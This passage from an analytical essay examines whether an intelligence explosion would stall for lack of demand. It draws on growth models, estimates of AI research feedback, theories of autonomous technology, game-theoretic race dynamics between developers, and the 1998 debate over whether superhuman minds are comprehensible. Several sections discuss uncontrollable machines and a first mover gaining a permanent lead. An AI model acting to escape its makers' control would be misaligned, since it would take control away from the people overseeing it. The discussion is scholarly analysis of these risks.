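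Acemoglu used this to suggest why technology in the late twentieth century favoured college graduates. As their number grew, machines that complemented their skills became more profitable to invent, and these machines raised graduates' pay relative to other workers'. Inventors were responding to demand for equipment, and the change in relative wages was a side effect that neither group of workers had asked for.

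### Letting machines do the research

So far, people have done the research. Suppose now that machines do it, and that research effort rises in step with technology, so S = A. The equation becomes

growth of A per unit of time = θ × A^(φ + λ).

Percentage growth is then θ × A^(φ + λ − 1). If φ + λ is exactly 1, technology grows at a constant rate. If the sum is less than 1, growth slows as technology improves. If it is greater than 1, growth speeds up. Each doubling of A then takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and A becomes infinite at a definite date.

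If A starts at 1 and θ = 0.05, technology initially grows by 5 percent a year. With λ = 0.9 and φ = 0.2, the exponents add up to 1.1, and A becomes infinite after 1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200 years. If φ is instead −0.5, they add up to 0.4, and after 200 years A is (1 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 200)^(1/0.6), or about 26.

| Year | φ = 0.2: level of A | φ = 0.2: yearly growth | φ = −0.5: level of A | φ = −0.5: yearly growth |
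|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 1,024 | 10% | 10 | 1.3% |
| 150 | about 1 million | 20% | 17 | 0.9% |
| 200 | infinite | infinite | 26 | 0.7% |

These values are illustrative, and the 200 years is not a forecast. They show that full automation of research does not guarantee an explosion, contrary to what Good thought. In both cases machines do all the research and keep getting better at it. In the case without an explosion, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the machines improve.

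### When automation produces a singularity

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) works out the conditions for an explosion in more realistic economies. It distinguishes between growth that accelerates without limit but stays finite at any given time, and growth that produces infinite output by a fixed date. If machines take over all production of goods while technology keeps improving, growth accelerates but stays finite. If machines take over all research, output can become infinite in finite time. The paper's condition for this is φ > 0, which is equivalent to φ + λ > 1 because the paper sets λ to 1.

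Partial automation may or may not be enough. If research consists of many essential tasks that cannot easily stand in for one another, the tasks left to humans hold everything back. Automating a constant share of the remaining tasks each year still helps, because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer jobs, but it produces steady growth and no explosion. If the tasks substitute for one another more easily, incomplete automation can suffice. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and φ is 0.5. Growth then explodes if a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a percent. (Jones later marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one.)

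Even complete automation might not remove every obstacle. Human researchers may be slowing down because each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, and a machine that absorbed knowledge faster could avoid this problem. But if good ideas are becoming rare, a better researcher would not change how many are left to find. Physical limits could also matter. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated, perhaps because power stations and other essential technologies improve far more slowly.

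Few economists take the infinite result literally. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call it physically impossible but still expect a large acceleration if machines can replace people in every essential task. Growth in Solow's economy stopped because investors could add machines but not workers. If computers can do the workers' jobs, investors can add both, and Growiec and Prettner think output growth could approach 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical growth rate of computing power.

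Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made a similar calculation for an economy with no technological progress. They estimated that a machine that does one person's work might cost about $15,000 to build. At that price, the economy would grow by more than 30 percent a year if people invested at least 20 percent of their income. The calculation generously assumes software as efficient as a human brain.

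They also use an estimate of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find across the American economy, which puts λ/(1 − φ) at about 0.32. Under the simple rule S = A, growth explodes only if φ + λ exceeds 1, which is the same as this ratio exceeding 1, so a ratio near 0.32 would produce no explosion. Growth could still explode in Erdil and Besiroglu's model because people use the extra output to buy more machines and more research. On this estimate, an explosion depends heavily on people choosing to reinvest.

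### How strong the loop is now

The rule S = A assumes that research effort rises by 1 percent whenever technology improves by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the actual response in AI research. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and the computing power used to train models. This is a weaker event than an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI capability becoming infinite in finite time. It requires

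return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1.

The return to research is λ/(1 − φ) again. They estimate it by comparing how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1, much higher than the figure for the economy as a whole. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests of AI models. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

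There is almost no direct evidence on this last number, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clearly measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, while 15 percent per point would require a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Laboratories' other measures of AI-led research also come largely from the laboratories themselves.

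On these numbers, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises research effort by about 0.6 percent. When φ = 0.2, this reduces the exponent from 1.1 to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.74, and the explosion disappears. But the estimate is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may have a stronger effect. In a July note published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

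Some evidence suggests limits on AI progress. In an experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human researchers' returns fell much more slowly. Algorithmic advances have also helped large training runs more than small ones, so progress might slow if laboratories could not obtain more computing power.

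However, Acemoglu's theory offers another explanation for this pattern. Laboratories have been buying more and more computing power, so their researchers have had good reason to look for algorithms that use it well. Without that growth, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work on smaller runs. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, which makes past dependence on computing power an uncertain guide to how the loop would behave if the supply stopped growing.

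### Who pays for research effort

All these calculations implicitly assume that someone keeps paying for S. The research equation has no budget in it, and setting S = A makes research effort rise with technology without specifying who buys the chips and electricity or why.

The assumption greatly changes the result. In the case where A becomes infinite after 200 years, A has reached 1,024 after 100 years and is growing by 10 percent a year. If the funders then hold research effort, S, at its current level, A reaches only about 16,000 by year 200, and its growth has fallen to about 1.1 percent a year. If they stop research altogether, A stays at 1,024.

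But continued research effort does not always require a bigger budget. If A measures the efficiency of software, a better program can get more research out of the same computers, so S rises without more spending. Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration covers this situation. To stop the acceleration, the funders would have to cut their spending or restrict what the machines do. If research also needs more chips, spending has to rise, and the funders can stop the acceleration by declining to pay more. The objection from need is therefore stronger if computing power is the bottleneck.

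Aghion and colleagues mostly assume that the economy invests a constant share of its income. In one exception, machines perform the first step of each innovation and humans must complete the second. If innovations follow one another almost instantly, each becomes obsolete before its inventor can earn anything. The return on human research falls to zero, people stop doing it, and growth tapers off. In this case an approaching singularity undermines its own funding, as the objection predicts. But this happens because competition wipes out profits, not because buyers fail to understand the products, and it would not happen if machines could also perform the second step.

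In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson treats growth as a market for investment capital. Technology determines the demand for capital by making projects possible, and human patience determines the supply. Hanson defines capital as anything that helps make products people want, so human wants still matter, but investors need only expect a return to invest.

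Investors want higher returns when they expect to be much richer later, because money today is then worth more to them. From this, Hanson derives the return R that the worst project still worth funding must produce:

R = (p − an)/(i − as).

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, a is their aversion to risk, n is population growth, i is the fraction of a project's return that the investor keeps, and s is the share of capital used to make more capital. Hanson's rough values for 1995 were p = 3 percent, a = 1, n = 1.4 percent and i = 0.5. With s at 34 percent, the required return R is 10 percent, and consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year. With s at 45 percent, R is 32 percent and growth is 13 percent. With s at 49 percent, R is 160 percent. The model allows very fast growth only if investors can find enough extraordinarily productive projects.

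A few spectacular inventions would not speed up the whole economy. Investors race to be first, so they start each project as soon as it looks barely profitable and use up most of the extra gains in the race. To raise overall growth, a technology must improve even the worst project that anyone still funds, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Hanson doubted that any single technology could do this quickly. He extended the historical rise in saving and suggested that the economy might reach very fast growth around 2150, although Nick Bostrom pointed out that the trend rested on only three reasonably good data points. Hanson later became more open to an early date, and wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that another singularity was "perhaps just around the corner".

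Hanson's conditions are demanding, but none of them requires an investor to want an explosion or understand where it would lead. AI research funding fits this description fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues report that laboratories' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. They add that the economy might eventually grow too slowly to support the rising cost, though this also depends on how falling prices affect research budgets. For now, investors are paying for much of S before the sales that would justify it. If they lost confidence in those sales, research effort could fall even while existing customers kept buying.

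## Technology that develops whether or not anyone needs it

In the growth models somebody always pays for research, even when the results aren't what the payer had in mind. Other writers give human wants a much smaller role and hold that technology follows a course of its own. If they are right, the first premise of the objection from need is false. Some of these writers try to explain why people adopt new methods, while others are concerned with the order of inventions, their pace, or what people will have invented in the end. But several of their claims are compatible with the premise.

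### Ellul and Winner on autonomous technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the classic case that technology is autonomous in a 1954 book, translated as *The Technological Society*. He wrote about "technique", meaning all the methods that people work out rationally and judge by their efficiency, whether in factories, offices, propaganda or sport. He argued that people no longer really choose among such methods, because once one has been measured as more efficient than another, that result determines which is used. Ellul also thought that when surgeons become able to perform a previously impossible operation, nobody chooses whether that operation should exist.

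Ellul also thought that technique grows almost by itself. Thousands of technicians make small improvements, each improvement creates problems and opportunities for other technicians, and nobody has to decide that technique as a whole should grow. He stated as laws that technical progress within a civilization is irreversible and that it proceeds geometrically. Demand plays little part in this account, because people mostly adjust their wishes to what technique already supplies.

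But a method can only be efficient for some purpose, and people have to choose that purpose. A refrigerator can run on an electric motor or by burning gas. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, electricity was not bound to win, and households ended up with electric refrigerators because the power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago. *Technological inevitability* (2008) summarizes the historian Thomas Hughes's finding that electric power engineers could have turned the same basic discoveries into several different kinds of machine. Histories in which each generator gives way to a more efficient one leave out these choices. The National Academy of Engineering's *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991) criticizes such histories for placing invention in a "hermetically sealed world" that affects society only once the work is finished.

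Ellul could fairly reply that households got a refrigerator either way, and that a choice between two designs does not show that people could have done without both. But he did not claim that technology's course was strictly inevitable. In his foreword to the American edition, he wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people recognized the threat to their freedom and set out to change course.

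The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and defended a more modest part of it. His main idea was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. The organizations that run large technical systems try to control their markets and influence their regulators, look for missions that suit their equipment, and promote the needs they serve. A space agency that has finished its moon programme, for example, still has rockets, engineers and contractors in many constituencies, so it has a strong reason to persuade the public of the need for another destination.

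If Winner is right, evidence of demand for a technology doesn't show that anybody wanted it beforehand. The premise about demand would then be true but would do little to support the objection, since developers could create the demand along with the product. But they can't always do so, because innovating firms fail at high rates, and they would not if they could make people want whatever they had built. Managers and officials also engage in reverse adaptation for ordinary reasons, so it gives little support to the idea that technology has a logic of its own.

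### Heilbroner's fixed order

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued more narrowly that the technology of production advances along a single path and that no society can skip a stage. The steam-mill follows the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant follows the steam-mill, and nuclear power follows electricity. The claim applies only to societies that want to develop such technology, and he knew that many had not wanted to.

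He offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier. Technology rarely leaps ahead; for example, nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years later.

Heilbroner explained the order by two constraints, existing knowledge and the skill and equipment of the whole economy. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine requires large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Many other industries must also adapt their products to a new machine, which takes capital that societies accumulate slowly.

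These constraints are real, but they don't show that technology follows a single path. If B requires A, then A must come first, but B need not come next, and people may never make it at all. Heilbroner quotes a list by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan that includes 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. He reads these clusters as a sign that inventions arrive in sequence. They are equally a sign that people can reach the same end by many routes, and the order in which they try them may depend on who is paying. Heilbroner admitted that arguments about sequence easily mistake an earlier event for a cause, and claimed only that the idea deserved further study.

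He also thought demand had a large influence on whether people take the next step. Inventors in France and later in England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system failed in both countries for lack of government interest or market stimulus. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner thought technology came to look like an impersonal force only under capitalism, because market considerations then governed how improvements were made and spread. So in his account, technology's apparent autonomy is largely the result of many people buying and selling. His fixed order is compatible with the premise about demand, since demand can still determine whether anyone pursues the inventions that are within reach.

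### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which the products of each stage help to create the next, so the pace of progress increases exponentially. Each method eventually reaches its limits, he argues, but another then takes over. His main example is computing, which has passed from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He plots how much computation a fixed sum of money could buy through the twentieth century, and points out that the curve runs smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression.

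In 2001 he published a simple model of the process. Let W be the stock of knowledge about making computers and V the power of the computers. Better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and better computers add proportionally more knowledge per year, so

growth of W per unit of time = k × W.

This is the borderline case of Jones's research equation, with steady percentage growth. To get faster growth, Kurzweil adds that people devote more and more resources to computing as it becomes more cost-effective. If these resources grow at a rate g and W starts at 1, then

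W = exp[(k/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)].

Suppose that k and g are both 5 percent a year. After fifty years, W reaches about 12 if resources stay constant and about 72,000 if they grow. Almost all of the difference comes from people's willingness to spend more on computers each year. The part of Kurzweil's law that produces the most dramatic growth therefore depends on demand, which autonomous technology is supposed not to need.

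For the same reason, the smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The Second World War disrupted much civilian research, but it also led the American army to pay for ENIAC, an early electronic computer designed to calculate artillery tables. The industry also had to work harder to keep to the curve. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If firms had stopped hiring, the curve would presumably have flattened.

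Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the singularity, denies that technology creates itself or develops autonomously. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he points to machine translation programs, which seem to work without people but depend on a vast number of examples that human translators produced, usually without payment or credit from the programs' owners. He also objects on political grounds, because he thinks a society that plays down human agency will end up denying people influence and dignity.

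Lanier is right about where technology has come from so far. But people can do all the work without anyone controlling the result, as happens with traffic congestion. His point would also be somewhat weaker if machines took over most research, because human effort would then account for less and less of each advance, although people would still have to supply the computers, or at least leave them switched on.

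### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This "technological completion conjecture" leaves the pace and order of development open. Funders can affect which capabilities come sooner, but under the conjecture even neglected ones will eventually be developed.

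Bostrom's reason is that general progress makes neglected projects easier. Suppose a capability would cost $100 billion to develop today, and nobody will ever pay more than $1 million for it. If better instruments and wider knowledge halve the cost every five years, it falls below $1 million after about 83 years, and a single enthusiast can complete the project. So on this conjecture weak demand only causes delay. But there must be some demand, because the cost never reaches zero and somebody must still want the capability enough to make the last small effort.

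Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of research to reach, or people might never develop a certain technology even though other research continues. A lasting, worldwide refusal to build superintelligence would be an example of the second. The conjecture rules out such a refusal, but the falling cost of neglected projects shows only that it would become harder to maintain, because more people could afford to break it.

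The conjecture also has no time limit. If people have not developed a technology after five hundred years, a defender of the conjecture can say that not enough time has passed. The conjecture also concerns capabilities, whereas an intelligence explosion is a fast process. People could build a superintelligence in small steps over three centuries, which would satisfy the conjecture without an explosion.

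### Competition

None of these theories gives a convincing reason why people would keep developing something they did not want. The political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested one, which he called "military–economic adaptationism", in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Some technologies make a society richer or better at war. Societies that have them expand or conquer others, while the rest shrink, submit or copy them. Over time, this competition narrows the range of technologies and institutions that survive.

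A ruler who thinks guns are barbarous may still have to buy them once the neighbours have. Guns can spread this way without anyone wanting or foreseeing a world full of them. This competitive pressure also helps explain why historians disagree. Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics may each be right at a different scale. A historian who studies one company or one decade will see people making choices they could have made differently, but across many societies and several centuries, competition has removed many of those who chose badly.

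This mechanism is weaker where there is less competition. Many countries have prospered without nuclear weapons because no neighbour was about to invade, or because an ally protected them. Selection also needs many trials, in which some groups adopt a technology, others do not, and the survivors can compare the results. If the first intelligence explosion could leave everyone, including its makers, without control, there might be no survivors to learn from it. Competition could explain why people approached an intelligence explosion, but it would not show that what they built was good for them.

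Vinge (1993) had already applied the argument from competition to superhuman machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the conference version of his paper. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law or custom against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Similarly, he argued that building in safety rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous version.

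But Vinge also says that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If nobody can control such a machine, it is hard to see what advantage its builder gains over a rival. Vinge's argument can still hold if people approach the machine by degrees, because each earlier machine gives its owner an advantage and nobody knows which one will be the last that people can control. He expected the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved, who might think they were just adjusting some parameters. The argument is much weaker if people can see the danger coming.

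A defence ministry that orders a machine because a rival has ordered one is still a paying customer, so this theory fits the weaker premise that somebody with money must expect the work to be worth paying for. But under competition, demand no longer depends on need. The ministry is buying because its rival is, the rival may be buying for the same reason, and both might be better off if neither machine existed.

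### Two games between rival developers

Game theory can make this precise. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back from building a much more capable machine or race to build it, without knowing what the other has decided. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and higher numbers are better. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

| This developer's choice | First game: rival holds back | First game: rival races | Second game: rival holds back | Second game: rival races |
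|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in either case, so both developers race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Both would race even if they sincerely said that nobody needs the machine.

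Trusting the rival does not make holding back the better choice in this game. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is better by 1 even if the rival is certain to hold back. The developers need something that changes the payoffs, such as a reliable penalty of more than 1 for anyone who races.

The second game is a stag hunt. If its rival holds back, a developer does best to hold back too, because it gets 4 if both hold back and only 3 if it races alone. If the rival races, the developer still does best to race. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. A developer has reason to race only if it fears that its rival will. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p and racing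 is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so a developer should hold back if it thinks p is more than 50 percent.

Which game the developers are playing depends on whether winning alone is better than joint restraint, and that depends heavily on whether the winner can control the machine. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 3, and that winning alone is worth 5 if the machine stays under control and 0 if it does not. If the probability of keeping control is q, racing alone is worth 5q on average, which exceeds 3 only when q is above 60 percent. A developer who is 80 percent confident of control is therefore tempted to race, as in the first game, while one who is 40 percent confident would rather hold back if the rival does too. Since nobody knows q, developers have to act on their beliefs about it, and an optimist and a pessimist may think they are in different games.

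Even in the second game, more rivals make restraint harder. Suppose one racer is enough to ruin the outcome for those who hold back, and each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all rivals hold back is then 90 percent with one rival but 48 percent with seven, which is below the 50 percent that restraint requires in this game. Inspections help by making each developer more confident that the others are holding back.

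Repeating the first game could sustain restraint. Suppose that the developers play it every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races forever. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ), while racing now is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ), because the developer gets 4 once and 1 every year afterwards. Restraint is the better choice whenever δ is above one third, which is an easy condition to meet. But this only works if the other developer can retaliate the next year. An intelligence explosion might give the first racer a permanent lead within a single round, and then the threat of retaliation would not deter it. Believing that the explosion would be fast and controllable therefore makes developers more likely to race, while believing that it would be fast and uncontrollable makes them less likely to.

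### The Mechanize essay and its critics

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the most direct recent statement that people have no choice about AI. It claims that physical constraints and economic incentives lead humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can only delay. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Besiroglu and Erdil also made the calculation of explosive growth without technological progress.

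Much of the essay revives Heilbroner's case with new examples. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities laid out in grids. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

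Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor is indispensable, but not that inventors would have carried on without funders or customers, because people who work at the same time usually share a market as well as a body of knowledge. Hall and Héroult could both expect buyers for cheap aluminium. The GPT-4 example gives even less support to the idea that technology develops autonomously. Barnett and colleagues date the arrival of the necessary computing power from a chip company's sales, so customers had paid for the very thing that made the invention possible. This doesn't contradict their view, since they include economic incentives among the forces that fix the future, but it does mean that their determinism depends on demand.

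Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restricted nuclear power, but say that this was easy because coal, oil and gas could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they argue that it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that a single generation of restraint is a weak test. They conclude, more narrowly, that people cannot forgo a technology that gives its adopters "quick, overwhelming" economic or military advantages.

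They think AI is clearly a technology that develops whether or not anyone needs it. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with no people present. They expect machines that replace workers to outcompete tools that only assist them, and a country that refuses the machines to fall far behind.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies to the essay almost section by section. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago notes that people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows. The ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Drago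 says that defenders of inevitability make their claim unfalsifiable if they answer that wheels and gears arrived eventually. He makes the same complaint about the narrower version, because its defenders can always say that a technology people passed over must not have had a decisive advantage.

Drago's best evidence that people can steer technology is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years until it could compete with fossil fuel on price. But renewable energy is a substitute for something people already had, and Barnett and colleagues allow that societies can choose among substitutes. To refute their narrower claim, he would need a case in which people permanently gave up a quick and overwhelming advantage. He is more persuasive about AI itself. Wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return, and most people at the company did not expect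 ChatGPT to succeed. Choices like these may have brought the technology forward by years, but others might still have developed it later.

Both sides have a commercial interest in their arguments. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago suspects that talk of inevitability is a way of recruiting them. His own company is working on AI that serves individual users, one of the alternatives he recommends. These interests are no reason to dismiss either argument, but people who believed the future was fixed would have little reason to recruit for it.

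Another reply concedes most of the historical argument. *Human agency at stake* cites Cornelius Drebbel's submarine of 1620, which attracted little enthusiasm and was not followed by a combat submarine for almost two centuries. The delay depended on circumstances, but submarines came once industry could support them. On this view, automation is equally inevitable, and people can decide only who owns it and who benefits. Those decisions are important, but they don't support the objection from need, which requires that people might not build the machines at all.

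The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the assumption that societies will always act as they do now. Kulveit grants in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but objects that the essay ignores the possibility of change. In terms of the two games, Barnett and colleagues assume that the developers are in the first and that no inspection or penalty will ever get them out of it. They also assume that whoever adopts the technology gains the advantage. This is plausible for a robot that cleans rooms, but it may well be false for a machine that its owner cannot control, and then their own condition for inevitability would not hold.

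## What "incomprehensible" means, and whether people pay for what they do not understand

Competition may push people to build machines they would rather not have, but somebody still has to pay for them. The remaining premises of the objection from need are that people demand only what they can understand, and that an intelligence explosion would be incomprehensible. These premises support the objection only if both rely on the same sense of "understand".

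If a machine designs a drug, there are at least four things people might not understand. The machine's makers might not know how it works, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by a training process rather than chosen by a person. They might understand the machine fairly well but still be unable to follow how it arrived at this particular molecule. Chemists might be unable to say what the molecule does in the body. And even if everyone understood the drug, perhaps nobody could picture a society in which machines had been designing drugs, and everything else, for ten years.

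Vinge's opaque wall is mainly about the society after the singularity, but a patient deciding whether to buy the drug cares mostly about whether it will help. Even if nobody can imagine that society, it doesn't follow that nobody would buy what the machines make. The objector must also show that the products themselves would be incomprehensible, or that people turn down a product they understand when they cannot foresee where the whole process leads. The second seems unlikely, since the first motorists bought cars without foreseeing suburbs or motorways.

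### The debate of 1998

In 1998, Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's idea from about a dozen writers and scientists. The argument continued on Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in radical technology. Many participants accepted that superhuman machines were possible but disputed the claim that people could not understand them.

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people have general language and can describe to one another things that none of them has experienced. They can even get a very stupid computer to follow almost anything if they spell it out in enough detail. He mentioned that quantum computers behave unlike anything in ordinary life, yet researchers had learned a great deal about them after only a few years of serious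 work. He also argued that humanity can understand more than any one brain can, because groups understand things that none of their members does.

This is a good answer to the claim that people could never understand a superhuman mind, but a weaker one to the claim that they would not understand it in time. If specialists need ten years to absorb an explanation and the machines change beyond recognition within one year, the explanation comes too late to be much use.

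In a mailing-list exchange between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney asked whether an insect's simple model of the world predicts people well enough for the insect's purposes. He thought it unfair to ask whether insects understand people, since they probably understand nothing. Butterflies flee from large animals, which is sensible because people sometimes catch butterflies. Lice, ants and cockroaches thrive around humans without knowing what a household is. People might similarly predict some of what superhuman minds will do, at a level of detail that matters to people.

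Finney's insect example is less reassuring than he suggests. Insects evolved their habits through the deaths of enormous numbers of insects with worse ones, and the habits fail when people do something new, such as spraying insecticide. But the example does show that prediction is possible without understanding, and a customer mainly needs prediction.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thought Vinge's "unknowable" meant "unpredictable", and that very few things are completely unpredictable. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain of the result, but anyone who followed the polls could say that Clinton would very probably win. Nielsen also thought people could rule out some futures. Even a machine that dominated the Earth could not send signals faster than light, as far as physicists know, and computer scientists have proved that no computer can solve certain problems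 efficiently. He was less sure that anyone could say much about the politics or economics of a world dominated by such a machine.

Bostrom was bolder, expecting a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that people could predict the broad character of the future from the values of whoever built the machine, provided that the builders passed those values on without serious mistakes. People might know that the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible and still have no idea what it would look like or how it would feel to live there. Bostrom also noted that if the future were totally unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which actions would help.

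His last point also weakens the objection from need. If people can know nothing about the world after an intelligence explosion, objectors cannot know that demand for its products would collapse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then working towards a self-improving AI, took the other side. He argued that all our default assumptions about the future come from evolution, from physics on the human scale, or from the way that human interests conflict, and that none of these would survive superintelligence. On his view, people could not sensibly answer the question of what life would be like afterwards. But he didn't conclude that anyone would decline to go there. He thought a singularity was close to inevitable for any technological species that did not destroy itself first, and he wanted to bring it about. (He later repudiated this optimism and became one of the best-known opponents of building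 superintelligence.)

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, although his intuition still favoured the strong claim. On the mailing list he restated his point more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson found little to object to in this wording and moved on to the question of speed, which also concerned Max More and Anders Sandberg. The milder claim is much more plausible, but it is not enough to support the objection. If the products of an explosion are only harder to understand than earlier ones, the objector has to say how much understanding a buyer requires.

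Vinge's comments in the same debate suggest that incomprehensibility may not deter people much. He expected engineers to turn to methods closer to biology for very large computer systems, and to lose the ability to predict in detail what the systems would do. He thought people would still use them in life-critical jobs, because the biological approach would probably be more reliable at that scale. He noted that people had trusted their lives to animals before, and gave Lassie as his example. A shepherd can rely on a dog he has seen work without understanding how its brain works.

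Damien Sullivan, in another of the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, thought that people already depended on superhuman products. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He considered the companies that make such things a kind of superintelligence, because they combine the work of thousands of people into designs too complex for any one of them to grasp. The comparison is imperfect, because almost every part of a 747 has an engineer who understands it and can answer questions after an accident, whereas an aircraft designed by a machine might have no such person. But an airline decides what to buy by looking at the price, the fuel consumption, the safety record and the regulator's certificate, not by interviewing the engineers, and it could judge a machine-designed aircraft the same way.

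### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied buyers who are worse off than the airline. A shopper can judge the colour of a coat before buying it, and the taste of a tin of tuna after opening it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third kind of quality, credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after the purchase. Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he can't tell from his recovery whether he needed the operation. A motorist is in much the same position when a mechanic replaces a part that may not have been faulty.

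Economists now call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality well even after using it. People regularly buy such goods from surgeons, lawyers, mechanics and vitamin sellers. These purchases are a harder case for the premise about understanding than the purchase of a mysterious machine with obvious benefits, because the buyer lacks both an explanation and a reliable way to check the quality.

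They manage because they have substitutes for judging quality. A mechanic who wants repeat business could lose it if the customer discovers a false diagnosis. A second mechanic can look at the car. A fixed-fee service contract removes the reason to invent repairs. Darby and Karni argued that these arrangements would never eliminate fraud, since detecting all of it would cost more than it saved. So credence markets work worse than the market for coats, and some customers stay away, but the rest keep buying.

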